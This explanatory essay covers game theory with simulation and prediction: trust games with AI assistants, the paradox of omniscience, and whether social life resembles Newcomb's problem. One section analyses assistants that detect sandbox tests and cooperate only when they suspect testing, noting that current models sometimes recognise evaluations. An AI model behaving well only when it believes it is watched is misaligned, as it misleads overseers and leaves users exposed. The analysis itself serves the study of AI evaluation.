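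If one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from the simulation. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of the railway chase, knowing where Holmes would get off would raise Moriarty's expected payoff from 40 to 100.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose a woman proposes a startup that would earn her and her partner 100 each. He would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password, one of 456,976 possibilities. She wouldn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she could cheaply simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money and end up with 200. He foresees this and turns the project down, so both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

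In other games, neither player can profit unless simulation has a moderate price, because the deal is unfair to one of them if simulation never happens and to the other if it always does. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation can make both players better off.

### An opponent with unpredictable dice

In the first trust game, simulation reveals exactly what the assistant will do, even if the assistant tosses a coin to decide. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Alice now learns only how likely the other player is to take each action, like an Omega that can read an agent's code but can't predict how its coin will land.

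In their example, Bob sends a robot to play for him. Alice and Bob get 20 each if she trusts the robot and it cooperates. If it betrays her, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. She can pay 2 to learn the probability q that it will cooperate. Trusting it is worth

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100

to her, which is positive when q is above 5/6, or about 83.3 percent.

Bob does better by sending a robot that cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time than one that always cooperates. If Alice simulates the 5/6 robot, she has already spent the 2, so trusting it is no worse for her than walking away. The analysis assumes that she settles ties in Bob's favour, so she trusts it and he profits from the extra betrayals. He also profits from them if she trusts it without simulating. Bob therefore never sends a robot good enough for Alice to earn back the cost of simulating it, so she doesn't simulate. They are then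 back in the original game, where she walks away. Bob exploits Alice much as an agent who one-boxes just over half the time exploits an Omega that predicts whichever choice is likelier.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, this weaker kind of simulation can't introduce an equilibrium that is better for both players. They assume that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both.

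Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. She might keep her money somewhere with higher taxes and better security, so that both sides get 10 if the robot cooperates, while a betrayal costs her 25 and gives Bob 25. The robot must not be able to tell how far she trusts it. Partial trust is worth 35q − 25 to her, so she prefers full trust only if

120q − 100 > 35q − 25,

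which means that q is above 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. Bob profits more from full trust, so he now has a reason not to let q fall any lower. At that point full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which more than covers the 2.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2 percent robot, but 8 percent of the time he sends one that always betrays. Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts partially. With these payoffs, her expected gain is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2.

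Unpredictable dice can also benefit both sides. The startup partner could safely join if he chose his password with a device that nobody could simulate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where the simulated player needs privacy, learning only the probabilities of that player's actions leads to better results than learning the exact action.

### Why foresight can be a handicap

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other drives on loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. Suppose that one of them is a predictor who always foresees what the other will do, and that the other driver knows this. The predictor's payoffs come first:

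| | Other driver swerves | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Predictor drives on | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the predictor foresees that the other driver will drive on, it swerves, because swerving gets it 1 and crashing gets it 0. If it foresees a swerve, it drives on. The other driver therefore gets 3 by driving on and 1 by swerving, so he drives on and the predictor has to give way. He can't bluff, because the predictor would foresee a last-moment swerve.

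The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. *Superior Beings* (Brams 2007), first published in 1983, uses game theory to study how a being with supernatural powers would act in games with ordinary people. Its chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* covers the 78 essentially different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of these, including Chicken, the all-knowing player gets an inferior outcome and the opponent gets his favourite. The paradox depends on the opponent knowing that the other player is omniscient. In Chicken, an opponent who took the predictor for an ordinary driver might swerve.

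Foresight hurts the predictor here because it amounts to moving second. If the drivers acted in turn, the first could lock the steering wheel, and the second would see this and have to swerve. Economists call this benefit of committing first the first mover's advantage. A predictor responds to the other driver's move as if it had already happened, even when both act at once, so the other driver gets that advantage. In matching pennies, moving second guarantees a win, so foresight helps. Alice also benefits from moving second, since she wants to see what the assistant does before she trusts it.

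A player can suffer merely from having the option to predict, as in this example from Kovařík and colleagues:

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Predictor plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, the other player does better with left whatever the predictor does, so he plays left, and she plays down and gets 2. If she can simulate him for free, there is a second equilibrium in which she always does so. He plays right, knowing that she will respond with up, and she gets only 1. She could choose not to simulate, but given that he plays right, this would not raise her payoff.

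Foresight can still help in a game that favours the first mover if the players would otherwise fail to coordinate. In the battle of the sexes, suppose each player values meeting at their favourite place at 2, meeting at the other place at 1 and being apart at 0. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each player gets 2/3 on average. A predictor who goes wherever the other player is going gets 1.

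A commenter on the online post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that someone who is merely very good at predicting has the same problem in Chicken. How good depends on the crash. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whatever the other driver does, and always acts on its forecast. If a crash is worth −k to the other driver, his expected payoffs are:

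- Driving on: 3p − k(1 − p)
- Swerving: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

Driving on is better when p is greater than (2 + k)/(4 + k). If a crash is worth 0, as in the table, driving on is better when the predictor is right more than half the time. If a crash is worth −100, the predictor has to be right more than 98 percent of the time. A fallible predictor is therefore harder to bully when a crash would be a disaster for both sides.

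Brams proposed to resolve the paradox by changing the rules to let players respond to each other with further moves after their first choices. He also described a second paradox that such moves may not resolve. In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) argues that the original paradox has no resolution under the ordinary rules, though he accepts that omniscience is an advantage in other games.

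Omega avoids the problem because it has no stake in the outcome, so it never has to give way to avoid a loss. A predictor with aims of its own could try to do the same by committing to drive straight ahead no matter what it foresees. But the commitment helps only if the other driver can foresee it, in which case the two are predicting each other.

### When the simulated party can tell

Alice's simulation is useful only if the assistant behaves in the sandbox as it will with her money. Kovařík and colleagues therefore assume that the AI either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it. They warn that this may get harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable. Bobble might also supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. Alice needs the assistant to be unable to tell whether it is in the sandbox, just as an agent who might be Omega's copy can't tell whether it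 is one.

Suppose Bobble builds an assistant that recognises a simulation with probability r, cooperates when it does, and betrays otherwise. Even if Alice simulates every time, this assistant passes with probability r, and Bobble then collects 150. Betrayal is therefore worth at least 150r to Bobble, compared with 25 for honesty, so simulation can deter him only if r is at most 25/150, or 1/6.

At r = 10 percent, the cooperative equilibrium still exists, but Alice has to simulate about 93 percent of the time and her expected gain falls to about 15.3. At r = 20 percent, a single simulation would still expose a treacherous assistant four times in five, but betrayal is worth at least 30 to Bobble even if Alice simulates every time, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

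This requirement is much stricter than the one in Newcomb's problem. An honest assistant always passes and a treacherous one passes with probability r, so the test's discrimination is 1 − r. Alice needs this to be at least 5/6, whereas an evidential decision theorist one-boxes if Omega's discrimination exceeds 0.001. The thresholds differ because the million is a thousand times the sum that the agent gives up, while Bobble's honest profit is only a sixth of what it could steal.

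Current language models sometimes recognise tests. Since 2025, AI developers and outside testers have reported that some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Experiments have found that models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance. Recognition rates vary with the model and with how realistic the test is, so there is no single figure to use for r. Counting the times a model writes that it is being tested is an imperfect measure, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

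Recognising a test makes the forecast wrong only if the model behaves differently as a result. A model may also suspect a test when it is in ordinary use. Suppose a model suspects that it is being tested in 80 percent of tests and 30 percent of ordinary uses, and behaves well only when it suspects this. Testers would see good behaviour 80 percent of the time, but users would see it only 30 percent. If the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, the testers' estimate would be correct.

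Running more simulations helps Alice only if the assistant doesn't recognise them all by the same clue. If it recognises each one independently with probability 40 percent, it passes two with probability 16 percent, just below the 1/6 she can tolerate. But if the same unrealistic bank account gives both simulations away, the assistant still passes both 40 percent of the time, so the second simulation has no benefit.

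## Is ordinary social life like Newcomb's problem?

Alice had to pay a programmer to find out what Bobble's assistant would do, but people learn a good deal about each other just from faces, voices and habits. They often act on it before the other person has chosen anything. In 2014 Nate Soares, who works on decision theory, argued that most decisions involving other people therefore have the structure of Newcomb's problem.

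### The driver who reads faces

The usual example is a 1984 story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version decision theorists now tell, a traveller has broken down in the desert and will die unless a passing driver takes him to town. He has no money with him, so he promises to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She cares only about money and is good at reading faces, so she takes him only if she expects him to pay. Nobody will enforce the promise, and once he is in town, paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing.

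Suppose the traveller values his life at $1 million. Let a be the probability that the driver rescues someone who would pay, and b the probability that she rescues someone who wouldn't. Their prospects in the desert are:

- Would pay: a × 999,000
- Would not pay: b × 1,000,000

Being someone who would pay is better if a is more than about 1.001 times b, so the driver's predictions only need to be slightly better than chance.

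Once he is in town, the traveller is like an agent who sees the million in a transparent box. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both keep the money, and only a theory that evaluates policies recommends paying. Many social decisions are like this. For example, an employee who is tempted to slack off already knows she has the job.

### Soares's argument

Soares's argument has four premises:

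1. People leak information about how they will choose through channels they don't control, such as fleeting expressions, posture and the rhythm of their speech.
2. Others act on this information before the choice. They seldom hire someone, share a flat or close a deal without getting to know the person.
3. If a person had been going to choose differently, they would have leaked different information.
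4. What others give or withhold is worth enough, considering how well they read people, to outweigh what the person would gain by choosing selfishly.

If all four premises hold, someone who reasons causally at the moment of choice will do badly. They think they may as well act selfishly now, whatever they have already signalled. Other people notice this tendency and keep their distance. Soares accepts that the fourth premise often fails, because many people's guesses about us make little difference to what we get.

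He illustrates the argument with a job interview. A candidate arrives looking either confident or shy, and then acts either boldly or timidly. A confident-looking candidate gets the job, worth $100,000, however they act. A shy-looking candidate doesn't get it, and one who acts boldly also gets laughed at, which costs the equivalent of $10. Acting timidly is therefore never worse, and it is $10 better for a shy-looking candidate. But people who are going to be timid look shy beforehand, so a candidate who accepts this argument doesn't get the job.

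Boldness has the higher expected value here if the chance of looking confident is at least one in 10,000 higher for bold candidates than for timid ones. That threshold depends on the invented payoffs, though. A borrower for whom having $50 this week is worth $55 comes out $5 ahead if she repays and $55 ahead if she doesn't. Being a repayer is better for her only if lenders are more than 11 times as likely to lend to repayers as to cheats. Depending on the stakes, then, others may need to predict only slightly better than chance or much better.

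### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

The philosopher David Gauthier had worked out a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was answering the Fool, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep an agreement when he would gain more by breaking it. Hobbes's answer was to have a powerful sovereign enforce agreements. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), Gauthier thought people could come to keep them through rational calculation alone.

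Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves his own aims best. A constrained maximiser, or conditional cooperator, keeps to a fair joint plan with anyone she expects to keep to it too, and otherwise acts as a straightforward maximiser would. She would cooperate with someone like herself even if both knew they would never meet again. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* describes Gauthier's conclusion as holding "under certain conditions", which can be stated exactly.

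People meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, c for mutual cooperation, u for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, with c greater than u. Players are translucent, meaning others can read their intentions better than chance but not with certainty. A share r of the population are conditional cooperators. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for another conditional cooperator and cooperates with him.

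- A conditional cooperator who meets another expects u + p(c − u).
- A conditional cooperator who meets a defector expects u − qu.
- A defector who meets a conditional cooperator expects u + q(1 − u).
- A defector who meets another defector gets u.

Weighting these by how often each meeting happens gives the overall prospects:

- Conditional cooperator: u + rp(c − u) − (1 − r)qu
- Defector: u + rq(1 − u)

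The conditional cooperator does better when rp(c − u) is greater than rq(1 − u) + (1 − r)qu. Dividing by rq(c − u) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u)/(c − u) + (1 − r)u / (r(c − u)).

The first term on the right compares what a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator with what two cooperators gain by working together. The second reflects the losses that defectors impose on conditional cooperators, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. If c is 2/3, u is 1/3 and half the population are conditional cooperators, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so p must be more than three times q.

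Suppose that each conditional cooperator correctly identifies the other player's type with probability h, and that two cooperators' judgements of each other are independent. Then p is h² and q is 1 − h, so the requirement that p exceed 3q is met only if h is above about 79 percent. The driver in the desert needs much less accuracy than this.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that one conditional cooperator recognises the other but isn't recognised in return, so she cooperates and the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining which values the measures of translucency can take. With the payoffs above, allowing for one-sided mistakes lowers the required accuracy to 75 percent, because when only one player makes a mistake, the two average 1/2 each, more than the 1/3 they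 would get if both defected.

Franssen still thought the argument failed to show that constrained maximisation is a rational choice of strategy. He argued that it may apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules. This is because the success of conditional cooperation depends on r, the proportion of conditional cooperators in the population. With the payoffs above, they do better than defectors only if p/q exceeds 1 + 1/r. If p/q is 5, they do better when they make up more than a quarter of the population and worse when they make up less. A newcomer can treat r as given. But if everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, each person has to predict what the others will choose, and universal defection is one of the stable results.

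Uzan-Milofsky reports that by 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several key points of his earlier view, and that he came to think the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point. He turned to the assurance game, in which each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does. Trust is still a problem, but nobody has to pass up a gain to cooperate.

### Emotions as visible commitments

The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions within Reason* (1988) how people might come to have readable dispositions. Someone who feels guilty about cheating will stay honest and miss out on what they could have gained by cheating. But if others can see that a person is prone to guilt, they will trust that person with opportunities they would deny to someone else. Frank thought emotions could serve as commitments because their signs, such as blushing and certain movements of the facial muscles, are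 hard to fake.

He also explained why defectors wouldn't disappear. Suppose, with the same payoffs as before, that a cooperator can pay 1/6 to find out reliably who else is a cooperator, and then deal only with those people. She then gets 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. If she trusts the next person she meets without checking, she gets 2/3 with probability r and nothing otherwise. Checking is better only while r is below 3/4. Below that share, cooperators check and outperform defectors, so they become more common. Above it, they stop checking and defectors do better. The population therefore settles at three quarters cooperators. Alice and Bobble were in a similar position, since she would have stopped simulating if he had always been honest.

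Frank's theory supports Soares less than it first seems to. If the traveller in the desert would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the guilt of not paying the driver, then paying is his best choice once he reaches town, even by a causal decision theorist's standards. The driver's prediction helps explain why people have such feelings, but someone who has them doesn't face Newcomb's problem when they choose. Gauthier's conditional cooperator does face it, because she has the same preferences as the defector and differs only in how she chooses.

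### Binmore's criticism

The game theorist Ken Binmore called this style of argument the "transparent disposition fallacy". He thought it relied on two doubtful assumptions, that people can commit themselves in advance to playing a certain way and that others can see they have done so. If both were true, people would be playing a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses a visible disposition, and nobody disputes that cooperation can be rational in that game. A rational player in the real prisoner's dilemma would defect when the moment came, whatever they had resolved earlier.

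Gauthier's condition partly answers the point about visibility, since it requires only translucency, not transparency. But defectors benefit from imitating cooperators, and successful imitation raises q. If p is 0.6 and q rises from 0.15 to 0.25, p/q falls from 4 to 2.4, and conditional cooperators who make up half the population start to lose out. Frank replies that signs of emotion are hard to imitate. His reply works only if this is true of the signs people actually rely on, and confidence tricksters succeed by faking some of those signs.

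One reply to the point about commitment is that dispositions form over years through upbringing and habit, not by acts of will, and a person can't drop them the moment it would be convenient. This seems true of many people, but it weakens Gauthier's claim that cooperating is *rational*. Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In one of his examples, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber's threats won't work. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence isn't. Gauthier's claim requires that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts it leads to. A two-boxer who wishes she were a one-boxer already rejects this inference, and so does Uzan-Milofsky, on the grounds that people naturally follow their own interest when it conflicts with the common one.

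### What the face shows

The premise that most needs testing is that people who were going to choose differently would have looked different beforehand. Suppose the driver in the desert can read present intentions perfectly. She meets 200 travellers and rescues the 100 who sincerely intend to pay. In town, 20 of the 100 hear a clever argument against paying and keep the money.

All 80 travellers who would have paid got a ride, compared with only 20 of the 120 who wouldn't, so the driver's readings distinguish payers from non-payers very well. But if a traveller first hears the argument in town, the driver has already read his face, and she would have seen the same sincere intention whether or not he was going to accept the argument. The premise therefore fails for him. He is like the student who talks herself into two-boxing too late to affect what her professor expects.

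A defender of Soares can reply that anyone who gives in to such an argument was already susceptible to it in the desert, and that a better driver would have noticed. That is possible if firmness shows in the face, but it is hard to believe that a driver could tell from someone's face how they will react to an argument they haven't heard, especially a good one.

Observers may also be picking up on something only loosely connected with the choice. A candidate may look shy to an interviewer because she slept badly. If tiredness makes people both look shy and act timidly, appearance and behaviour will match, but a tired candidate who managed to act boldly would have looked just as shy when she came in.

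People also have some control over what they show. Soares mentions that players of poker and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, struggle to control signals they normally give off involuntarily. As players get better at this, their signals become less useful for predicting what they will do.

### Ordinary reasons for the same conduct

People keep promises and return favours for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. The most obvious is that they will meet again. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability d of another, and that a partner who has once suffered a defection never cooperates again. With Gauthier's payoffs, cooperating every time is worth c/(1 − d), while defecting is worth 1 now and u in every later round, or 1 + du/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

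d ≥ (1 − c)/(1 − u),

which is 1/2 if c is 2/3 and u is 1/3. So a person who has at least an even chance of meeting the same partner again should cooperate on ordinary causal grounds. If the partner tells others, the two need not even meet again.

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, accounts for both intuitions about the boxes by distinguishing repeated games from single ones. Given Lewis's link between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, one should take one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both if it is played once. If that is right, one-boxers may be applying a habit that is sound in repeated games to a game played only once.

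Concern for others can have the same effect. Suppose a player counts each unit of her partner's payoff as worth w of her own. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth c + wc to her and defecting is worth 1. If he defects, cooperating is worth w and defecting is worth u + wu. For the payoffs above, cooperation is better in both cases if w is more than 1/2, so she doesn't need to guess what he will do or consider what he guessed about her.

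These explanations often fit better than Soares's. People tip in restaurants they will never visit again, after a meal the waiter would have served anyway. No earlier reading of the customer's character affected what the customer got, so habit or decency is the simpler explanation. Soares also describes two unreliable acquaintances who can't keep a job and blame their luck. He attributes their trouble to a demeanour they can't disguise, but an employer can learn that someone is unreliable by watching them miss deadlines, without judging their demeanour.

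Soares accepts that reputation and a sense of honour account for much of this behaviour, and that people probably acquired them by living in small groups where the same people met repeatedly. He replies that these motives, whatever their origin, help people in encounters that do have the structure of Newcomb's problem. He may be right, but people with these motives could have succeeded without one-boxing, so successful social life is weak evidence for it.

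### Which real cases count

Philosophers have argued about whether Newcomb's problem ever occurs in real life. Lewis counted prisoner's dilemmas as everyday examples. He required only a process whose result could support a prediction of the agent's choice, whether or not anyone makes one. The other prisoner's decision is such a process, even if he never thinks about the agent.

Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 comes from the sums of money in Newcomb's story, and everyday dilemmas can have a higher one. With Gauthier's payoffs, if the partner matches the agent's choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m/3 and defecting is worth m/3 + (1 − m), so an evidential decision theorist cooperates only if m is more than 3/4. Lewis noted that when two people are too unlike each other, or tend to choose at random, every theory recommends defecting, though he was willing to call this a version of Newcomb's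 problem too. So even if he was right that prisoner's dilemmas are everywhere, those in which the theories differ may be much rarer.

Others deny that the two problems are the same. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that some prisoner's dilemmas are a pair of Newcomb problems and others aren't. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects even the weaker claim that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. José Luis Bermúdez objects that a prisoner who is confident that her partner will match her can't also take seriously the outcomes in which they differ, and without those outcomes she no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. This is a good objection to the case of exact copies, but it has less force when prisoners match 75 percent of the time, because one pair in four still differs.

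In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed examined the proposed realistic cases of Newcomb's problem and rejected nearly all of them. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the only ones Ahmed accepted were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong.

Ahmed uses the tickle defence to reject medical cases, such as one in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The gene presumably causes smoking by giving people a craving. A person can feel whether they have the craving, and once they know that, smoking gives them no further evidence about the gene, so an evidential decision theorist can smoke. The same reasoning applies to reading faces. If the driver reads only a feeling that the traveller can notice in himself, his later choice gives him no further evidence about what she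 saw. Schwarz doubts that people know their own desires well enough for this defence to work in general. Soares's examples fit that doubt, since he has in mind signals that people send without noticing.

Schwarz also thinks that Newcomb's original problem is more realistic than it looks, because the agent only has to *believe* that somebody has predicted the choice. In his example, someone swallows a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows her a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box, and tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, also under the pill. The opaque box holds $1,000 if she took only that box yesterday, and nothing otherwise. The money goes to her favourite charity. She has already seen the experimenter correctly foresee other people's choices. Those people could be paid actors, and the story could be false, but Schwarz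 expects that many people would still give the story a credence above 0.8.

Suppose she gives it a probability of exactly 0.8 and thinks that otherwise the contents are unrelated to her choice. The small prize is a hundredth of the large one, so an evidential decision theorist would take one box if she expected to repeat yesterday's choice more than about 50.6 percent of the time. Her predictor is herself a day earlier, a replica of the kind Lewis described. Schwarz's other candidate, from the philosopher Michael Resnik, is the Calvinist who believes that God has already decided who will be saved and takes virtuous conduct as a sign of salvation.

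This is a good answer to the objection that Newcomb's problem could never arise, but it doesn't help Soares much. He claims that causal reasoners actually lose opportunities, which can happen only if other people really do predict them. A Calvinist who is wrong about predestination, for example, faces Newcomb's decision but gains nothing from the supposed forecast.

In an abstract titled *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, R. A. Briggs argues that cases where decision rules give different answers are rare, and that we can often handle them by redescribing other parts of the problem. In the job interview, for example, we might treat the candidate's preparation the night before as the decision. Resolving to be bold then causes her to look confident, so every theory recommends it. We can likewise count the traveller's guilt in his payoffs. But some cases would remain, such as a traveller who feels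 no guilt and had no chance to prepare.

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory first brought out the conflict over conditional probabilities, became more sceptical still. According to Slezak, he at first accepted Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems but later changed his mind, comparing them to "Escher's famous staircase", a drawing of a staircase that is impossible as a whole even though each step looks fine.

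### Translucent players

Game theorists can model people who partly read each other without using Newcomb's problem. Standard game theory treats players as opaque. When a player considers switching to another action, she assumes that everyone else will carry on as before. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) instead model translucent players, who believe that others might notice the switch and change what they do.

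In Halpern and Pass's example, each of two firms must decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose that suing is worth $1 million, being sued costs $20 million, and each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other would learn of its plan and sue in return. Suing then gains $1 million but costs an expected $2 million, so both firms hold back. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might benefit from spying on each other.

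They also worked out which actions rational players could ever choose if there were no limit on what they might believe about others' reactions. No such belief can justify an action whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. With Gauthier's payoffs, cooperation passes this test, since its best result is 2/3 and the worst result of defecting is 1/3. Unlike the programs that read each other's code, these players don't need to know each other's plans, only to have beliefs about what would happen if they changed their own.

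Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, applied the idea to laboratory experiments. Suppose that cooperating costs a player k and gives the partner B. A player who intends to cooperate thinks that the partner will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, the partner would detect it with probability α and defect too. Her expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: βB − k
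- Switching to defection: (1 − α)βB

Cooperating is better when αβB is greater than k. If the benefit is ten times the cost and she thinks the partner is as likely to cooperate as not, she only needs to believe that the chance of detection is above 20 percent. If the benefit is just twice the cost and the partner's odds are the same, even certain detection isn't enough to make cooperating better.

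Similar calculations match several patterns that experimenters have found. People cooperate more when the benefit is larger relative to the cost. They contribute more to a common fund in larger groups, where more people might notice a selfish choice and react to it. But when firms compete on price, adding firms makes cooperation less common, because one firm that undercuts the rest takes all the sales.

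Players in these experiments are anonymous and use computers, so their partners cannot detect anything. Capraro and Halpern suggest that players still act on beliefs from everyday life, which are arguably out of place in the laboratory. They cite research showing that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of eyes make people more generous. But nobody had measured α, and they say that other factors probably contribute. A rival theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also fits all the patterns they consider.

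The model differs from Newcomb's problem, in which nothing the agent does now can affect what the others have done. If one firm's decision to sue leaks and the other firm responds, the decision has *caused* the response. A causal decision theorist who expected this would hold back too. Some of what Soares describes may work the same way. A person who starts planning to cheat during a conversation may look uneasy, and the other person may back out.

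An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky comes closer to separating the two. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, about 90 percent of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63 percent when they didn't. Capraro and Halpern suggest that a player who already knows the other's choice doesn't need to fear the other's reaction. Evidential reasoning would produce the same difference, because a player's own choice can be evidence about a like-minded partner only while the partner's choice is unknown. Shafir and Tversky called the players' reasoning "quasi-magical" because people seemed to act as if their choice could influence the other player's while knowing that it couldn't.

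## How accurately people and language models predict human choices

Soares's argument and Gauthier's condition both depend on how well people predict what others will do. Psychologists and economists have measured this since the early 1990s, mostly by letting strangers talk and then asking each to predict the other's move in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Forecasts after a conversation

Robert Frank ran the best-known of these experiments in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, to test his theory that cooperators give themselves away. They put 99 students who had never met into groups of three. Each group learned the rules of the game and talked for 30 minutes, and the players could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each player then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and forecast what each of them would do. Two players who cooperated with each other got $2 each,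 and two who defected got $1 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got $3, and the cooperator got nothing.

The players cooperated about 74 percent of the time. Those whom a partner expected to cooperate did so in about 81 percent of cases, and those whom a partner expected to defect did so in about 57 percent. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
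|---|---|---|
| Forecast was cooperation | 130 | 31 |
| Forecast was defection | 16 | 21 |

The forecasters were right 76 percent of the time, barely better than the 74 percent they would have achieved by forecasting cooperation for everybody. But their forecasts were informative, because they expected cooperation from 89 percent of the partners who cooperated (130 of 146) and 60 percent of those who defected (31 of 52), a discrimination of 0.29.

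Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, tried to repeat the result. Their first study, with 60 students, found no sign that the players could predict each other. In case small differences in method were to blame, they ran a second study, with 84 students, that followed the original more closely, and then a third with 158. In both, the forecasts were more accurate than chance. The paper combines these three studies with the original and two earlier replications, by Jeannette Brosig in 2002 and Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues in 2012. All six studies left out players who had openly said they would defect. Partners always believed such players, so including them would have made the forecasts look more accurate.

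Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio. Let h be the chance that a forecaster expects cooperation from someone who cooperates, and f the chance that a forecaster expects it from someone who defects. The odds ratio is

[h/(1 − h)] / [f/(1 − f)],

and it equals 1 when the forecasts are worthless. The pooled figure was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

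An odds ratio does not fix the discrimination, h − f, but it does set an upper limit. If the odds ratio is R, the difference is greatest when forecasters are equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, and it is then

(√R − 1)/(√R + 1).

The pooled result gives a discrimination of 0.19, with forecasters expecting cooperation from about 60 percent of cooperators and 40 percent of defectors. The ends of the confidence interval give 0.07 and 0.31. The true figure is probably lower than 0.19, because forecasters expected cooperation too often. If they expected it from 70 percent of defectors, for example, the same odds ratio means they expected it from 84 percent of cooperators, a discrimination of 0.14.

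The six studies' results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the pooled figure is an average over situations that really differ. The only study that found no effect had the largest groups, of three or four people, which fits Frank's suggestion that people predict better after a closer conversation. Of the three new studies, the third had the highest odds ratio, 4.0. Its players knew that the others would learn their choices, but Sparks and colleagues saw no reason why this should make players easier to predict. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio falls slightly, to 1.99.

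Some participants in the new studies may have already known each other, but this probably matters little for the pooled result. In Brosig's experiment, the very few players who already knew each other predicted each other perfectly. In the first of the new studies, such players predicted each other no better than chance.

### Small talk, films and photographs

The students in all these experiments knew while they were talking that a game would follow. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes, and only then told them about a prisoner's dilemma. Each player could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. The players cooperated 66 percent of the time. They then guessed what the other two had done and earned $1 for each correct guess.

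They guessed right 109 times out of 206. If someone had shuffled their guesses at random among the players, about 108 would have been right. To convert such a result into discrimination, let p be the share of players who cooperate. Then

discrimination = (share correct − share correct by chance) / (2p(1 − p)).

For these players it is about 0.01. When they guessed how the other two had treated each other, they did slightly worse than chance.

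Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to other students. Viewers who learned about the game only after the video came close to beating chance, with a discrimination of about 0.10. Viewers who knew about the game from the start managed about 0.03. The first group's success came entirely from women guessing about men and men guessing about women. Nobody had predicted this pattern, so it may well be a fluke. Two viewers of the same video agreed about the players no more often than expected by chance, so the videos probably did not contain a sign of cooperation that everyone could read.

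An earlier experiment found that people who crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands and face were less generous in a similar game. Research assistants counted these gestures in the videos. Players who made more of them were no more likely to defect, and observers were no more likely to expect them to defect.

Contestants on one television game show that ends in a prisoner's dilemma have more at stake than students playing for a few dollars. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) asked people to watch the show and estimate how likely each contestant was to cooperate. On average, the observers rated the contestants who cooperated 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who defected. If a partner had cooperated with the probability these observers stated, the contestants would have faced a discrimination of 0.07.

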